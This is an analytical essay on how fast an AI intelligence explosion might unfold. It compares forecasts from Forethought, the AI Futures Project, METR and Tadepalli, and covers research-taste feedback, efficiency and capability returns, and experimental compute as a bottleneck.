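One of Forethought's reasons is that AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, chip designs or chip production. These loops run at different speeds, and AI will probably automate the faster ones earlier. Forethought therefore expects an explosion in 2027 to come mostly from software, while a later one is more likely to depend on making more chips. If AI hasn't taken off by the 2040s, the faster loops have probably failed to cause an explosion, and only the slower ones remain.

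The other reason is that if AGI comes late, it will probably be because each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow, and those difficulties would continue during takeoff. On this reasoning, a late arrival is evidence of a slower takeoff rather than a cause of it. This agrees with the illustration as long as algorithms keep improving until AGI arrives. However, neither reason accounts for the chips that would have accumulated by 2045, which would matter a great deal if AGI were late only because a single idea was missing.

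Forethought draws practical conclusions from the forecast. It thinks a slower takeoff would be safer, partly because institutions would have more time to use AI workers that people can still control. It also expects China to have more influence after a long wait, and weighs this against the extra safety.

The AI Futures Project reached a similar conclusion about dates by simulation. Its December 2025 model has three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and experiments and learn from the results. Once it matches the best human researchers at this, it improves itself without human help. The fastest takeoffs usually require research taste to improve so quickly that each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last, even without more chips.

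The group compares its simulations with its previous model, in which each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. Feedback from research taste is at least that strong in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those in which a superhuman coder (an AI much faster than a company's best programmers) arrives in 2027. Very strong feedback is therefore about twice as likely when the coder arrives early, although most of the early simulations still don't have it.

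The AI Futures Project partly built this correlation into the model by assuming that AIs which improve quickly at coding also tend to improve quickly at research taste. The assumption is plausible, since the same methods may well help with both, but the 35% can't confirm it. Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is right, and he trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than new evidence about any one input.

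The forecast dates are also sensitive to the model's assumptions. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the model has 33 parameters, while METR's own has eight. One of the 33 determines whether the length of tasks that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and changing it alone could move full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. If this parameter has much less effect on what happens after that, it would produce many late dates without slow takeoffs, which would weaken the link between timelines and takeoff speed.

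The group's 18-month estimate for takeoff, which Gan uses, doesn't vary with the date, so it isn't evidence for or against a correlation. It also covers a period that ends before superintelligence. For the full period up to superintelligence, the AI Futures Project's model gave Lifland a 26% chance of less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three years. His figures are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's work on chips and the wider economy, and because AIs might turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

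By spring 2026, the AI Futures Project had shortened its timelines, and Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was earlier than late 2029. If the model is right that shorter timelines correlate with faster takeoff, an earlier median should also shift some probability towards a faster takeoff. But that depends on why he changed his mind. Evidence that AI is improving its own research would justify expecting both an earlier date and a faster takeoff, whereas evidence that companies are spending more on chips would mostly affect the date.

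### Whether the research loop is strong enough

A software explosion requires each round of research to improve AI enough to more than offset the greater difficulty of the next round. In Ord's equation, this means λ divided by β must be greater than one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates this ratio from recent AI progress and adds the condition that AI must also take over research tasks quickly enough.

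Tadepalli adds it because the standard equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, a research project consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each chip on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do.

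AI has to both become more efficient and learn to do more of the tasks. If it becomes very efficient but people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, those tasks eventually limit the pace of research. If it learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, developers have to spread the same chips over more work. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, a laboratory in which AI can do half the tasks could speed up research at most about sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. If extra work on one task can't make up at all for too little work on another, the limit is twofold.

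Efficiency is the weaker of the two in his estimates. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. Comparing these on a logarithmic scale gives a return of 1.07:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain that a self-sustaining explosion needs. Measured in doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, the threshold is 1, and the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Earlier estimates that Tadepalli collects fall on both sides of the threshold, with 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models.

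The invented takeoff in the table assumes a return of 1.67, and AI labour grows 1,000-fold in 5.4 years. With the same β and starting growth rate, this would take 9.3 years at a return of 1.07, and about 3 years or about 19 at the two ends of Tadepalli's interval. Uncertainty about the strength of the loop changes the estimated length of takeoff almost as much as the hundredfold differences in hardware and difficulty did.

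Capability seems to be improving faster than it needs to. Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously required people. After removing the part of the trend that came from more compute, he gets a return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. But METR's tests are mostly software tasks with clear results, and the hardest parts of research may not become automatable as steadily.

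To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of a software explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and because the data come from when people still did most of the research. A more reliable finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws.

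Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. Both conditions held in 85% of the draws with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Estimates of the rate differ widely. One group inferred from the prices of open models that the compute needed for a fixed score on a science test falls 3.2-fold a year. Another found that only a small part of past progress, worth about 9% a year, would have helped at every scale, and that most of the rest made large training runs more efficient. Most measurements also concern the compute needed to train AI, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the compute needed to use it.

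*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, also separates capability from efficiency, according to Tadepalli. Cunningham's group focuses on directly measuring how strongly AI progress responds to each. Tadepalli instead derives these responses from assumptions about research tasks, which lets him use older data but makes his results depend on those assumptions.

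### What the laboratories measure

AI companies could supply better evidence, but they report different statistics, and it isn't clear which statistics matter for an intelligence explosion. Staff at Anthropic divided the company's research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. The company published only the overall shares, so Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings to estimate how quickly the work that only people can do is shrinking.

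Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code. If so, AI does much of the work, but the figure doesn't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive. If programming had taken up a third of a researcher's time and now took none, the researcher could work at most 1.5 times as fast. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate the measured speed-up of AI programmers and their human colleagues, but no one has run a good study of it every six months for several years. In the AI Futures Project's post, he says people at Anthropic and OpenAI already report some acceleration. Such reports give little idea of how large it is.

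Even good measurements over a few years might not settle the matter. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Growth is clearly accelerating, but if the pattern continued, the measure would never become infinite, whereas the simplest models of an explosion predict that it would do so at a fixed date. He suggests that governments could require laboratories to report their generation times. If these stopped getting shorter, that would suggest the acceleration was about to end.

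### Experiments still need chips

Tadepalli's model includes the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute they would need for experiments. The need for experimental compute could be the main obstacle to a software explosion. Researchers test algorithms by training models with them, and these experiments already use much of a laboratory's research compute. A laboratory that replaced 1,000 researchers with a million AIs would have a thousand times as many proposals but no more chips to test them on.

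Tadepalli notes that estimates of how easily labour can replace experiments range from not at all to quite easily. AIs could plan each experiment more carefully, test ideas on smaller models, work on problems that need little compute, or choose better experiments. If a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and AI raises the number that lead to an improvement from 5 to 10, progress doubles on the same chips. This is why the AI Futures Project puts so much weight on research taste, and why automating more coding helps less and less in its model.

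But in the group's median case, with research taste alone, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in only 38% of simulations. If the first takes four months, five doublings would take about 30 months at the median pace, compared with 11 months if each took 70% as long as the last. More chips and better coding make takeoffs in the full model faster than this, so even a forecast known for its software explosion usually relies on new hardware for part of its speed.

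If experiments are the bottleneck, an early takeoff has fewer chips at the start but may gain new ones faster, since growth in compute could slow around 2030. In Gan's formula, takeoff lasts 18 months if compute doubles every six months. If compute grew by only 30% a year, takeoff from the same starting point would last about 27 months. To finish in 18 months despite the slower growth, a laboratory would have to start with 2.5 times as much compute, which it could acquire by waiting eight months at present growth rates. So if AGI is equally difficult in both cases, the larger stock of chips soon makes up for slower growth, and the later takeoff is faster. This advantage can easily disappear if AGI is harder in the later case. Because research speed rises only with the square root of compute, a takeoff that required ten times as much research would need 100 times as much compute to finish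 in the same time.
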